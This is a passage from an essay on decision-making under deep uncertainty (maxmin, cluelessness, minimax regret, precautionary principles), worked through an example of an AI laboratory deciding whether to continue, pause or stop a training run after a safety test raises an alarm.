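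Epstein and Schneider accept that dynamic consistency may be limiting, but argue that a theory without it cannot predict what people will do unless it also explains how they settle conflicts between their earlier and later preferences. The condition seems most natural when each stage has its own separate uncertainty, as it might if every phase of a training run brought an unrelated hazard. It fits the laboratory's case poorly because the two results of one test depend on the same unknown fact.

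The smooth ambiguity model shares this difficulty with maxmin. In *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022) found that the model's users can both keep to their plans and ignore what can no longer happen only if a condition similar to the one for maxmin holds.

### Planning around later choices, or committing to a plan

The manager could instead keep the original priors and accept that their preferences will change. Under consistent planning, which the economist Robert Strotz introduced in the 1950s, the manager predicts what they will choose later, treats those choices as fixed, and picks the best option available now. Bradley and Steele compare this to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would jump overboard when he heard the sirens. Economists usually describe such planning as a game between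 a person's present and future selves. Siniscalchi (2011), in *Dynamic choice under ambiguity*, instead derives it from assumptions about how one person ranks whole decision trees, which include later choices as well as outcomes.

Under consistent planning, the manager should be willing to pay up to 25 to avoid the test. This seems right as a description of what a far-sighted person would do, but it is less attractive as advice. In *Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency*, Epstein and Ji (2019) ask why anyone would recommend a rule that produces inconsistent plans and then also recommend acting strategically against one's future selves to deal with them.

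If the manager could commit to continuing whatever the result, the test would do neither harm nor good, because the manager would ignore it. The manager should be willing to pay up to 25 for a way to commit, the same amount as for avoiding the test. A laboratory would need a way to bind whoever is in charge later, such as a stopping rule written in advance.

The drawback appears when the test raises a flag, because continuing is then worth −107 if the test reads correctly. The plan looked acceptable beforehand because a clear result, which is more common, would have made continuing worth +79. A manager who keeps to the plan after a flag is relying on a gain from a result that didn't occur, which breaks the principle that choices should depend only on what can still happen.

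It would also be hard to defend in public. The laboratory would have run a safety test, seen a flag, and gone ahead because it had decided earlier that the result would make no difference.

### Whether refusing evidence can be reasonable

Some philosophers and statisticians have questioned whether refusing evidence is always a mistake. In 2008 Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld published examples in which someone with imprecise probabilities in effect gives something up to avoid free evidence. They also discussed cases in which a person values not knowing something for its own sake. In Bradley and Steele's example of the second kind, a friend offers to reveal the killer to someone about to read *Murder on the Orient Express*. The reader can sensibly decline. This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, because knowing the ending makes the book less enjoyable, so the information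 isn't free.

The laboratory's case is harder to excuse, because the test changes nothing about the system or the options. Bradley and Steele remark that a sensible person would ignore unhelpful evidence rather than pay to remain ignorant of it. They also think a rational person may have imprecise probabilities. To hold both views, they replace maxmin with a more permissive rule that forbids an option only if another option is better under every prior in the set.

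After either result, continuing is worth anywhere from −107 to +79, so this rule allows the manager to continue or stop. Before the test, the reviewer who trusts it doesn't know which the manager will choose. To that reviewer, accepting the test could be worth 56, 25, 0 or −31, depending on how the manager responds to each result. Paying a small fee to avoid the test is worth slightly less than 25. Neither option is clearly better, so the rule allows either.

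Bradley and Steele prove that their rule never requires anyone to refuse free evidence. For each prior under consideration, the rule will later allow the choices that are best by that prior. By Good's theorem, those choices are at least as good as deciding without the evidence, so refusing is never certain to be better. They also argue that no plausible rule for imprecise probabilities does better, because every such rule sometimes permits people to pay to avoid evidence.

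This is better than having to refuse, but it gives the manager little guidance. The rule even allows them to continue after a flag and stop after a clear result, which loses 31 on average if the test reads correctly.

### When it pays to sample for longer

In practice tests are rarely free, and a laboratory can often choose how much testing to do. Epstein and Ji study this choice with a version of Ellsberg's urns. One urn holds equal numbers of red and blue balls. The other leans towards one colour by a fixed amount, but the person betting doesn't know which colour. Before betting on a colour from either urn, the person can watch a noisy signal that tends to drift up if the second urn leans towards red and down if towards blue. Each moment of watching has a small cost.

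The person uses maxmin with a range of probabilities, centred on one half, that the second urn leans towards red. If the range is wide enough, they should refuse to watch and bet on the known urn. If it is narrower, they should watch until the evidence clearly favours one colour and then bet on drawing that colour from the second urn.

The cut-off can be low. In Epstein and Ji's numerical example, a winning bet pays 1, the more common colour makes up 62.5 percent of the second urn, and watching costs 0.01 per unit of time. Someone whose range is 48 to 52 percent should watch for a while, but someone whose range is 47.5 to 52.5 percent should not start watching.

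When watching is a hundred times cheaper, their formulas give the following averages:

| Chance that the urn leans towards red | Average time spent watching |
|---|---|
| Exactly 50% | 132 |
| 25–75% | 167 |
| 5–95% | 216 |
| 2.5–97.5% | 0 |

More ambiguity makes an ambiguity-averse person gather evidence for longer, but beyond a certain level they gather none. They plan for the worst case, which is that the evidence reveals little, so they expect to need more of it. Ambiguity also makes the second urn less attractive, so a short sample is unlikely to change their bet. When ambiguity is high enough, the sample they would need is so long that it isn't worth collecting.

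Epstein and Ji use a rectangular set of priors, so people in their model refuse evidence only because observing it is a burden. That burden can be mental effort, which may explain why some people in experiments passed up a chance to learn about an unknown urn when doing so had no visible drawback.

The model also applies to a choice between two hypotheses, such as whether a drug works. If everyone whose prior is in the set would stop testing and accept the same hypothesis, the maxmin decision-maker should do so too. But when the two errors are equally bad, the decision-maker may be right to stop even if all of them would continue. Each of them is confident about how informative the next observation will be, while the maxmin decision-maker is not. So if all of a laboratory's reviewers want another test, it doesn't follow that a maxmin manager should run one.

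### Agreeing on a reading beforehand

Even someone with a single probability can have reason to refuse a result if they doubt that people will interpret it correctly. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that an expected-utility maximiser who is unsure of updating correctly may be rationally required to turn down free, relevant information. Suppose a manager knows that the test is accurate but fears that colleagues will read the result the wrong way round and act on their mistake. If the chance of that is above about 36 percent, the laboratory would do better to continue without the test.

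A laboratory with a disputed test should therefore try to settle what each result means before running the test on the system in question, for example by trying it on models already known to be bad. Suppose the reviewers' estimates that the test reads correctly run from 10 to 90 percent, so that a maxmin manager would stop after either result. The laboratory then tries the test on three bad models, and it flags all three. Each flag is four times as likely if the test reads correctly, so the lowest estimate rises from 10 to 88 percent. Following the test is now worth at least 45, compared with 25 for continuing without it. If the test had flagged none of the three, the laboratory could have reversed its interpretation of the results and gained just as much. Two flags out of three would leave the reviewers' estimates too far apart, and the laboratory would have to try more models.

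This assumes that the test treats the known models and the new one alike, which the reviewers might also dispute. They should settle that before they see the result, because afterwards anyone who already wants to stop or continue can call the result accurate if it supports them and misleading if it doesn't. If they still cannot agree on how to read the test, a maxmin manager should leave it out and base the decision on the 15 percent that everyone accepts.

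## Options that cannot be ranked

A maxmin manager always gets an answer, because the rule reduces a whole range of probabilities to its worst case. The economist Truman Bewley, in *Knightian Decision Theory*, a 1986 paper that a journal published only in 2002, set out a theory that sometimes gives no answer. He dropped the axiom of completeness, under which a person must either prefer one of any two options or find them equally good. People who break this axiom have incomplete preferences. Under Bewley's unanimity rule, with C as the set of priors:

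a is better than b if and only if EV(a under P) > EV(b under P) for every P in C

The laboratory's reviewers put p, the chance that the system is bad, between 5 and 40 percent.

| Comparison | If p is 5% | If p is 40% | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause or stop | +67 or 0 | +11 or 0 | Pausing is better |
| Continue or pause | +75 or +67 | −100 or +11 | Unranked |
| Continue or stop | +75 or 0 | −100 or 0 | Unranked |

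Continuing is better than pausing only if p is below about 7 percent. That is a small part of the range, but the two options cannot be ranked if their order differs under even one prior.

Unranked options differ from equally good ones. If continuing and pausing were equally good, any small improvement to the pause would make pausing the better option. But even if the pause lost nothing, instead of 5 units, continuing would still be ahead by 75 to 72 at the 5 percent estimate, so the two would remain unranked. Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, makes a related point about Buridan's ass, which starved because it could not choose between two equally good options. People easily pick arbitrarily in a tie, but they can find it deeply uncomfortable to choose when there are strong reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them.

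Maximality, the permissive rule that Bradley and Steele favour, forbids an option only if another is better under every prior. It lets the laboratory continue or pause, but not stop. If the laboratory couldn't pause, the rule would let it continue or stop. Adding an option can therefore rule out one of two permitted options and leave the other, as Mogensen (2019) points out in *Maximal cluelessness*. This seems harmless here, since being able to pause is a good reason not to stop.

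A series of permitted choices can still cause a needless loss. Suppose the laboratory pauses, resumes before running the test, and then pauses again. Maximality permits each step, but the laboratory has lost an extra 5 units.

### Inertia and the status quo

Bewley's theory also includes an inertia assumption, under which people leave the status quo only for something they prefer. A laboratory that had already paused would then stay paused until it had run the test, because resuming is not better under every prior.

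The status quo is less clear when a process is already running. If the status quo is that the process continues, the laboratory should continue, because no alternative is unanimously better. If it is the world before the process began, stopping would preserve it by leaving the world without the finished system. But pausing is unanimously better than stopping, so the laboratory should pause. If the laboratory could not pause, it would continue on the first reading and stop on the second. Inertia therefore gives an answer only after someone has decided what the status quo is. Legal disputes about the burden of proof raise a similar question.

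What counts as the status quo matters again after the test. A clear result would lower the reviewers' estimates to between 1 and 14 percent, and they would all agree to finish the system. A flag would raise the estimates to between 17 and 73 percent, which makes continuing worth anywhere from +13 to −264, so continuing and stopping would be unranked. The laboratory should then keep to the status quo, which means leaving the run halted if the status quo is now a halted run, or resuming despite the flag if it is still a run in progress. Anyone who proposes to "pause and follow the test" is assuming that the status quo will be a halted run, and should get the managers to agree to that before the pause.

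A preference for the status quo can also be a bias. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, suggest checking for this by asking people who think it would be bad to increase some quantity whether it would be good to reduce it. If they reject both changes, they should explain why the present level is the best one, since most possible levels are not. *Reversal test*, a summary on the website LessWrong, gives the example of asking people who object to longer lifespans whether shorter ones would be better.

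A manager who wants to keep training at the present pace, and thinks that going faster or slower would be worse, should explain why a pace that probably reflects the budget and the supply of chips is also the best one for the world. A critic who wants to stop because more capable AI would make the world worse should likewise say whether they would also delete last year's models and, if not, why AI happened to reach its ideal level this year.

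The critic has a fairly good reply. People can finish a system later, but may be unable to withdraw one that others have come to depend on. It can therefore make sense to stay at the present level for now, even if it is not the best level in the long run. Bostrom and Ord accept that people can often meet their challenge. Their test also works best for quantities that can go up or down a little, such as the pace of training, so it is less suited to a decision to abandon a run.

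A more direct check is to ask whether the manager would restart the run if a hardware fault had halted it overnight, just after the alarm, and left a good checkpoint. A manager who would let the run continue but wouldn't restart it after a crash is basing the decision on an accident. Inertia allows this, which is a serious weakness, although people who can't rank their options have to settle the choice some other way.

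### The argument from cluelessness

Every reviewer agrees that pausing is better than stopping, but only because the table leaves out most of the long-run effects of either choice. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman used our ignorance of such effects to argue against consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* sets out the argument, which in condensed form runs:

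1. Many acts, including trivial ones, affect which people are born.
2. Those people affect who is born after them, so the effects spread through history and nobody can trace them.
3. The consequences we can foresee are therefore a tiny part of the total.
4. If the right act is the one with the best actual consequences, we can hardly ever tell which act is right.
5. But we can tell that Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust, so consequentialism is false.

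Greaves accepts much of this as a claim about actual consequences. Someone who helps an old lady across the road slightly delays other people, which can change when a couple conceives and therefore which child they have. Greaves denies that such effects fade over time, since each new child goes on to affect others. She also denies that they cancel out. If an act had 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit, the total would on average be about 80 units from zero, and this average distance would grow with the number of effects.

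But people have to choose by expected value, and the problem looks much less serious when they do. For any story in which helping the old lady leads to a dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which failing to help her does. If the two stories are equally probable, they cancel out when we compare the expected values of the two acts. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it harmless. Halting a training run also changes when people go home and whom they meet, but those effects give the laboratory no reason to prefer halting or continuing.

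This reply relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities when the evidence favours neither side. Lenman rejects the principle because it can contradict itself. If you know only that someone will take a book from a shelf, you might give "red" a probability of one half, since the book is either red or not, or a lower probability by dividing equally among all the possible colours. Greaves replies that a restricted version must still be right, even if nobody has worked out the exact restrictions, because doctors and scientists rely on similar reasoning. Elinor Mason, in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004), argues that we can't defend the principle independently but would have to abandon practical rationality without it.

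Other effects do not come in matching pairs. In complex cluelessness, as Greaves defines it, we have some reasons to think that one act will tend to have much better long-run effects, other reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Her main example is a charity that distributes bed nets against malaria. Saving children's lives affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. Inconclusive arguments on both sides do not justify setting the probabilities at 50–50. The effects a finished AI system might have, such as speeding up medical research and concentrating power in a few hands, do not match each other either.

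*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, which would make the problem larger than Greaves believes. Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, goes further. He argues that if you help the old lady instead of going to the pub, there may be no fact about which children would have been born if you had gone to the pub. On that view, there may be no fact about how the actual consequences of the two acts compare, let alone one we could know.

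Mogensen turns complex cluelessness into an argument about which charity to support. The Against Malaria Foundation saves a young child's life for roughly $4,500. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on an experience for a sick child. Mogensen argues that someone who wants only to do the most good need not prefer the first, for these reasons:

- Long-run effects make up almost all of the difference in expected value. One estimate he cites values a cut of a millionth of a percentage point in the risk of human extinction at no less than a hundred million lives.
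- The evidence about those effects is so unclear that a reasonable set of priors includes some that favour each charity.
- Maximality is a plausible rule, and under it a person prefers an option only if every prior agrees.

Mogensen admits he can't prove the second of these claims, and says he is inclined to believe the malaria charity is better. But he says he can't find a satisfactory decision theory that explains why.

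The same reasoning would leave the laboratory with no guidance. At the 40 percent estimate, pausing is only 11 units better than stopping. If pausing instead of stopping also had long-run effects that the reviewers could only place somewhere between −100 and +100, pausing would no longer be unanimously better, and maximality would permit all three options.

### Replies to the argument

One reply is to settle on a single best estimate and maximise expected value. Greaves thinks this may turn out to be correct, while Mogensen considers it naive about how little we know. *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (2023) suggests a version in which the estimates in these cases are distinctively fragile, meaning that further thought or evidence could easily change them. A fragile estimate can still be used to make a decision, but its fragility is a good reason to look for more evidence.

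Adam Elga argued for precise probabilities in 2010 with an example that Mogensen describes. You know that you will be offered two bets in quick succession. The first pays you $15 if a claim is false and costs you $10 if it is true. The second pays you $15 if the claim is true and costs you $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5. But if your probability for the claim runs from 30 to 70 percent, the expected value of each bet alone ranges from −$2.50 to +$7.50, so maximality lets you refuse both and give up a guaranteed $5.

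Someone who compares whole plans would not refuse both bets, because taking both is better under every prior. Elga's example therefore seems to count against judging each choice separately more than against having a range of probabilities. But the person has to follow a plan, and may have to explain why a second choice that is fine by itself becomes wrong because of the first.

Another reply keeps the range of plausible probabilities but allows a choice to be justified without unanimity. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* argues that this range has no sharp boundary, so it can matter how many priors support an option and how extreme the others are. Continuing beats pausing across only about 2 of the 35 percentage points in the reviewers' range, all at the optimistic end, so the laboratory has more justification for pausing than for continuing.

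Some philosophers put more trust in experience and habit. Joanna Burch-Brown, in *Clues for consequentialists*, argues on statistical grounds that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences. Thorstad and Mogensen (2020), in *Heuristics for clueless agents*, argue that people can rationally follow simple procedures even when they don't know which act is best. These replies are easier to apply to everyday choices than to an AI system with few precedents. Greaves also notes that decisions about careers, children and wars involve complex cluelessness, yet most people make them without paralysis. She takes this as a sign that the worry is either excessive or has a different source.

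### Bracketing

Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, propose setting aside the effects we are clueless about and deciding on the rest. They illustrate this with a simplified version of the two charities. A bed net is worth 10 to the child it saves, and a wish is worth 1 to the child who receives it. Future generations lose 100 if resources run out and gain 50 if they don't. The chance that resources run out is 30 percent if the donor pays for the wish, and anywhere from 30 to 80 percent if the donor pays for nets. Counting future generations, the wish has an expected value of 6 and the nets have one anywhere from −60 to 15, so the two options are unranked. If the donor sets aside the effects on future generations, the nets are better, because they are worth 10 and the wish is worth 1.

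The simplest version ignores every person for whom the evidence doesn't settle which option is better, and it can pick a clearly worse option. Suppose one option gives 20 units of benefit to either Ann or Ben, and you have no idea which. The other gives 10 units to whichever of them the first would leave out, and 1 unit to Carl. The first option always produces 20 units in total and the second 11. But you can't tell which option is better for Ann or for Ben, so the simplest version ignores them both and picks the second option because it is better for Carl. Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer a version that uses the largest groups for which the evidence does settle which option is better. Here the largest group is all three people, so their version picks the first option.

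Even the better version has a troubling result for the laboratory. Suppose that current customers bear the 5 units a pause loses, and that every other effect falls on later generations. Under the reviewers' range, continuing and pausing are unranked both for later generations and for everyone together. With later generations bracketed out, only the effects on customers count, so continuing is better because it avoids the loss of 5 units, despite the possible loss of 400 that caused the alarm.

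The three options also cannot be ranked consistently. Continuing is better than pausing, and pausing is better than stopping because it is better when everyone is considered together. But continuing and stopping rank equally, because neither affects the customers. Kollin and colleagues accept that their theory can produce inconsistent rankings, including complete cycles. They suggest first ruling out plans that are worse when all effects are counted, and only then bracketing. This would eliminate stopping, but continuing would still rank above pausing.

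It may also be hard to say which effects remain after bracketing. A contributor to the online discussion *Bracketing cluelessness* notes that people may be unaware of some of the ways their actions have effects. If those effects are complex and unfamiliar enough, a verdict that looked clear may no longer hold. A laboratory could find that it is clueless even about how its decision would affect next year's customers.

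### Disagreement about whether the outcome is good

Bostrom and Ord note that even known consequences can be hard to judge, and *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) raises this doubt about the whole long-term future. Work to prevent human extinction is valuable partly because people expect the future to be good, and the paper finds that strong enough doubt makes this work less cost-effective than certain global health charities.

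The reviewers had a similar dispute about the comfortable world in which AI does most paid work. Suppose that half of them value that world at +100 and the other half at −100. For the second group, the options have these values:

| | If p is 5% | If p is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | −115 | −220 |
| Pause and follow the test | −85 | −85 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 |

The second group would always stop, so no option is better than any other if the unanimity rule has to cover both groups. Maximality therefore permits all three. Even if the reviewers agreed on p, they would still disagree about whether to pause or stop.

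The reviewers could use q, the probability that the comfortable world is good, but pausing would beat stopping across the whole range of p only if every reviewer put q above about 89 percent. Giving the two groups equal weight amounts to setting q at 50 percent, which makes stopping the best choice. Choosing equal weights is as much a political judgment as a prediction.

### Minimax regret

Some rules choose between options that the unanimity rule leaves unranked. One of these is minimax regret, which Savage proposed in 1951. An option's regret under a given prior is the amount by which it falls short of the best available option under that prior. The rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest:

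Largest regret(a) = max over P in C of [highest EV under P − EV(a under P)]

| | Regret if p is 5% | Regret if p is 40% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | 111 | 111 |
| Pause and follow the test | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Stop | 75 | 11 | 75 |

Minimax regret favours pausing by a wide margin. Unlike maxmin, it counts missed benefits as well as losses. If the range ran up to 60 percent, maxmin would favour stopping, but minimax regret would still favour pausing, because the largest regrets would be 200 for continuing, 21 for pausing and 75 for stopping.

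The dispute over values changes this. If the rule has to cover both groups of reviewers, with p between 5 and 40 percent, the largest regrets are 220 for continuing, 85 for pausing and 75 for stopping. Stopping has the smallest, so the laboratory should stop, but only if a unit means the same to both groups. If the second group valued the comfortable world at −70 instead of −100, the largest regret for pausing would fall to about 71, and the laboratory should pause instead. People who disagree deeply about what makes a good world are unlikely to agree on a common scale.

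The rule's best-known fault is that adding an option can reverse its ranking of the others, even if nobody would choose the new option. Suppose the reviewers again agree about values, and the laboratory could also triple the project's scale, but only by committing today. This would triple the gains and losses from continuing, so the larger project would be worth +225 at 5 percent and −300 at 40 percent.

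| | Largest regret with three options | Largest regret with the fourth |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 111 | 150 |
| Pause and follow the test | 8 | 158 |
| Stop | 75 | 225 |
| Triple the project | – | 311 |

Tripling the project has the largest regret, so the rule excludes it. But its potential gain at 5 percent is so large that pausing now has a larger regret than continuing. Under the rule, the laboratory should now continue, even though nothing about continuing or pausing has changed. Someone who wanted the run to continue could therefore get their way by adding a reckless proposal to the agenda. The unanimity rule doesn't have this fault, because it compares two options without reference to any others.

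### Robust satisficing

*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2022) examines robust satisficing, a rule for choosing an option that does well enough across the widest range of circumstances. The paper discusses the rule in connection with methods that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND for decisions under deep uncertainty. A laboratory that used the rule would first have to define "good enough". The table shows the part of the reviewers' range in which each option meets each of four possible standards.

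| Lowest acceptable value | Continue | Pause and follow the test | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5–20% | 5–40% | 5–40% |
| 10 | 5–18% | 5–40% | Never |
| 50 | 5–10% | 5–16% | Never |
| 70 | 5–6% | Never | Never |

A laboratory that wants only to do no worse than stopping can pause or stop. If it wants a gain of 10 or 50, it should pause, and if it insists on 70, it should continue. Above a standard of about 63, the rule favors the option with the best chance of a large benefit, however badly that option could turn out. A laboratory with a high standard could call continuing "robust" even though it would miss that standard almost everywhere in the range. But adding the option to triple the project would not change the order of the other three, because each option is measured against the same fixed standard.

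Mogensen and Thorstad discuss two challenges to the rule. The first is that its appeal may come from probabilities it is meant to do without. Measuring the width of each range, as in the table, treats the steps from 5 to 6 percent and from 39 to 40 percent as equally important. If the laboratory has grounds for that, it seems to know more about the probabilities than it has admitted. If it has none, another way of measuring the range might favour another option.

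The second challenge is that it's unclear why someone who cares about robustness should settle for good enough instead of looking for the option that performs best across the range. Mogensen and Thorstad look for an answer in decision theory and voting theory. For instance, if each reviewer votes for every option they find acceptable, robust satisficing picks the option with the most votes. This may suit a group that has to act together without agreeing on a best choice. But the laboratory's reviewers would first have to agree on what is acceptable, and the two groups that disagree about the comfortable world could not do so.

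## Precautionary principles

Regulators have often had to decide about chemicals and medicines before people agreed on the probabilities or on what would be acceptable. Many appeal to a precautionary principle, a rule that allows or requires people to act against a serious possible harm before anyone has proved it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* traces the demand for such rules partly to past failures such as asbestos. Officials waited for proof that asbestos caused lung disease, and by the time they had it, they could no longer prevent much of the damage.

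The term "precautionary principle" covers many different rules. Sunstein (2002), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, notes that at least fourteen international documents contain some version of the principle, and that the definitions are incompatible.

### Harm, knowledge and remedy

In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson pointed out that all versions of the precautionary principle share a three-part structure. The harm condition sets how bad the possible damage must be, and the knowledge condition sets how much evidence of it is needed. The remedy is what people should do if both conditions hold.

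| Text | Harm condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Charter for Nature (1982) | Possible adverse effects | People do not fully understand the effects | Do not proceed |
| Rio Declaration, Principle 15 (1992) | Serious or irreversible damage | A threat, without full scientific certainty | Do not use the uncertainty to postpone cost-effective measures |
| "Seas at Risk" declaration (1994) | A serious worst case | A small doubt about safety | Stop the activity |
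| Wingspread Statement (1998) | Harm to health or the environment | A threat, even if science has not fully established cause and effect | Take precautions, with the burden of proof on the activity's proponent |

The Rio wording came from a United Nations conference, and the Wingspread wording came from a meeting of about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists. The Wingspread wording is stricter because it also covers harm that is neither serious nor irreversible, and it requires anyone proposing an activity to show that it is safe.

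### Excuses, burdens of proof and orders

On a narrow reading, the Rio wording only rules out the bad argument that a manager need not pause because nobody has proved the system dangerous. The manager could still continue for another reason, such as an expected value of +25 if the chance of a bad system, p, is 15 percent. *Five charges against the precautionary principle* (Sandin, Peterson and colleagues, 2002) calls this kind of version argumentative, because it limits the arguments people may use and leaves the choice of act open.

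Sunstein considers weak versions of the precautionary principle truisms, though useful ones. In one survey, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until people are sure it is a problem. The philosopher Daniel Steel, who defends the principle, thinks even a weak version would change how officials decide. He argues that cost-benefit analysis needs numerical probabilities, so an agency that won't act without them is using uncertainty as an excuse.

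Versions of the precautionary principle that shift the burden of proof matter most when the evidence is inconclusive. If the company must show that p is below 5 percent before it may continue, the reviewer who puts p at 15 percent would halt the run, though one clear result from the second test would lower that estimate to 4 percent. The reviewer who puts p at 40 percent would need two clear results to let the run continue. If critics must instead show that p is above 50 percent before anyone may halt the run, a flag would raise the first reviewer's estimate only to 41 percent, so the run would continue.

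The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that shifting the burden of proof means requiring proof of safety up to some standard, not absolute proof. Shifting the burden also gives a company a reason to investigate whether its product is safe, which it may prefer not to do if the product counts as safe until someone proves otherwise. An AI company can take on the burden voluntarily by writing thresholds it must meet before going further.

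Other versions prescribe an act. Sunstein borrows a list from the law professor Richard Stewart, which for the laboratory would include:

- a margin of safety, such as continuing only if p is below 10 percent, half the break-even chance
- the best available technology, such as the strongest containment anyone has built, unless the company can show that there is no appreciable risk
- a prohibition on continuing unless the company can show the same thing

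Some people build caution into the estimate instead of the decision rule. Toxicologists usually divide the dose that seems acceptable in animals by 100 before they apply it to humans. This is sensible as a working assumption, but a laboratory that doubled its risk estimate from 15 to 30 percent for safety, and then applied a cautious decision rule, would be counting its caution twice. It would also lose track of how much benefit it was giving up.

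### Gardiner's limits on maximin

The best-known formal version of the precautionary principle uses maximin, which picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Maximin is cruder than maxmin expected utility, which compares averages. Only stopping the run rules out a bad system, so maximin favours stopping even if the probability of a bad system is one in a million.

In 1975 the economist John Harsanyi criticized maximin, which the philosopher John Rawls had used in his theory of justice. In his example, you live in New York and can choose between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago that you can take only if you fly out immediately. The plane might crash, so under maximin you should take the dull job. Harsanyi thought it irrational to base a choice like this on a very unlikely disaster.

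In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed keeping maximin but using it only under certain conditions, which he adapted from Rawls:

- The probabilities are unavailable, or at best extremely insecure.
- The people choosing care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes are realistic.

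These conditions exclude Harsanyi's example, because airlines have good accident statistics and the traveller cares a lot about the better job. Gardiner thinks that his version explains why people buy insurance, and that much of the argument over climate policy is about whether the conditions hold.

For the training run, the requirement of realism is probably the easiest to meet. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster finds that scholars of the principle all seem to agree on this requirement. An alarming evaluation is evidence that harm is a real possibility, especially if the laboratory can explain how the behaviour would cause it outside the test.

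The condition on probabilities is only partly met. The reviewers can't agree on a figure, and no one has a record of similar systems to estimate one from. But a range of 5 to 40 percent is still information, and maximin doesn't use it. A manager who applied maxmin expected utility to this range would pause.

Whether the rejected options are unacceptable depends on what −400 stands for. The company's owners might reasonably risk losing a lot of money, but the condition holds if people could permanently lose control of a bad system. It also depends on how accurate the test is. With a perfect test, the worst outcome of a pause would be −5, which is hardly unacceptable, so Gardiner's version would no longer reject pausing. Plain maximin would still favour stopping, and following it at 15 percent would mean giving up an average of 80 units to avoid any chance of losing 5.

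### Whether a gain of 100 matters little

The case depends on the remaining condition, that the potential gain from continuing matters little. Stopping guarantees 0, and continuing could bring 100. Taken at face value, that gain is too large to meet the condition, because it is a quarter as large as the possible harm. Someone who thinks p is 5 percent would give up an expected 75 units by stopping.

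Suppose instead that the gain is worth only 10. Continuing then breaks even when p is 2.4 percent, which is below every reviewer's estimate. Even a pause has a value of −1.4 for the most optimistic reviewer, so they would all vote to stop. With so small a gain, Gardiner's maximin rule is reasonable, but the reviewers don't need it because ordinary expected value leads to the same decision.

The philosopher Greg Bognar generalised this objection in 2011, arguing that wherever Gardiner's rule applies, treating the outcomes as equally likely and maximising expected value gives the same answer. Defenders of the rule reply that equal probabilities are made up when nobody knows the odds, and that they create an illusion of control. That is a fair reply to Bognar, but it doesn't help in the laboratory's case, where every estimate in the reviewers' range leads to the same choice once the gain is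 small enough.

Some defenders understand "matters little" differently. The economist Jonathan Aldred takes it to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. Someone who believes this about a bad AI system should reject the table, because in the table the catastrophe is only four times as bad as the benefit is good.

It also matters who would receive the gain. The philosopher Catriona McKinnon compares two ways of being wrong about climate change. Governments might spend money unnecessarily, or do nothing and leave later generations a planet on which survival is very difficult. She argues that the second would be a far greater injustice. If the laboratory's 100 units were mostly profit, her argument would apply well. If they were mostly medical treatments, the patients who died waiting for them would have lost more than money. A safety evaluation cannot show whether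 the gain would be mostly profit or mostly treatments.

Even people who want a formal rule disagree about which one is precautionary. In an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, a lake seems to be dying, and adding iron acetate might save it, make no difference because the lake will recover anyway, or fail. The chemical would do harm worth −5 to land animals, and the death of the lake is worth −12. The worst outcome is −17 if the chemical is added and −12 if it isn't, so maximin favours doing nothing. But the largest regret is 5 from adding it and 7 from doing nothing, so minimax regret favours adding it. Hansson thinks doing nothing is the precautionary choice, while the economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to missed benefits. *There is no core to precaution* rejects the search for a single rule and argues that a handful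 of practices from navigation together match people's intuitions about precaution better than Gardiner's principle does.

### Steel's consistency and efficiency

Steel's own version, from a 2015 book, holds that uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction in the face of serious threats. That rule is fixed, but people applying the principle fill in the harm condition, the knowledge condition and the remedy. The remedy must be proportionate, which Steel divides into consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the principle must not also recommend against its own remedy, and efficiency means choosing the least costly of the remedies that meet this test.

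To apply the principle, you choose a safety target, treat any failure to meet it as the harm, and then choose the least demanding knowledge condition that is still consistent. Suppose the laboratory's target is to avoid any catastrophe, and that the finished system, good or bad, would prevent an unrelated disaster that has a 1 percent chance of happening. If a bare possibility of catastrophe were enough to trigger the principle, it would forbid both continuing and stopping. If the trigger is a best estimate of the chance of catastrophe above 1 percent, the principle forbids continuing and allows stopping.

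Pausing also passes, and it loses less than stopping, so it is the more efficient choice. But the laboratory could not resume after a single clear result, because the 15 percent reviewer would still put p at 4 percent. Getting p below 1 percent would take three clear results in a row, from tests with unrelated errors. In the original example, without the unrelated disaster, that plan is worth about 32 units, compared with 51 for acting on one test. Following a strict version of the principle can therefore still be much better than abandoning the run.

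Efficiency ranks only the remedies that meet the safety target, so it differs from cost-benefit analysis. If stopping were the only remedy that met the target, Steel's principle would recommend it however large the forgone gain. The laboratory therefore has to consider that gain earlier, when it chooses the target.

### Does the principle forbid everything?

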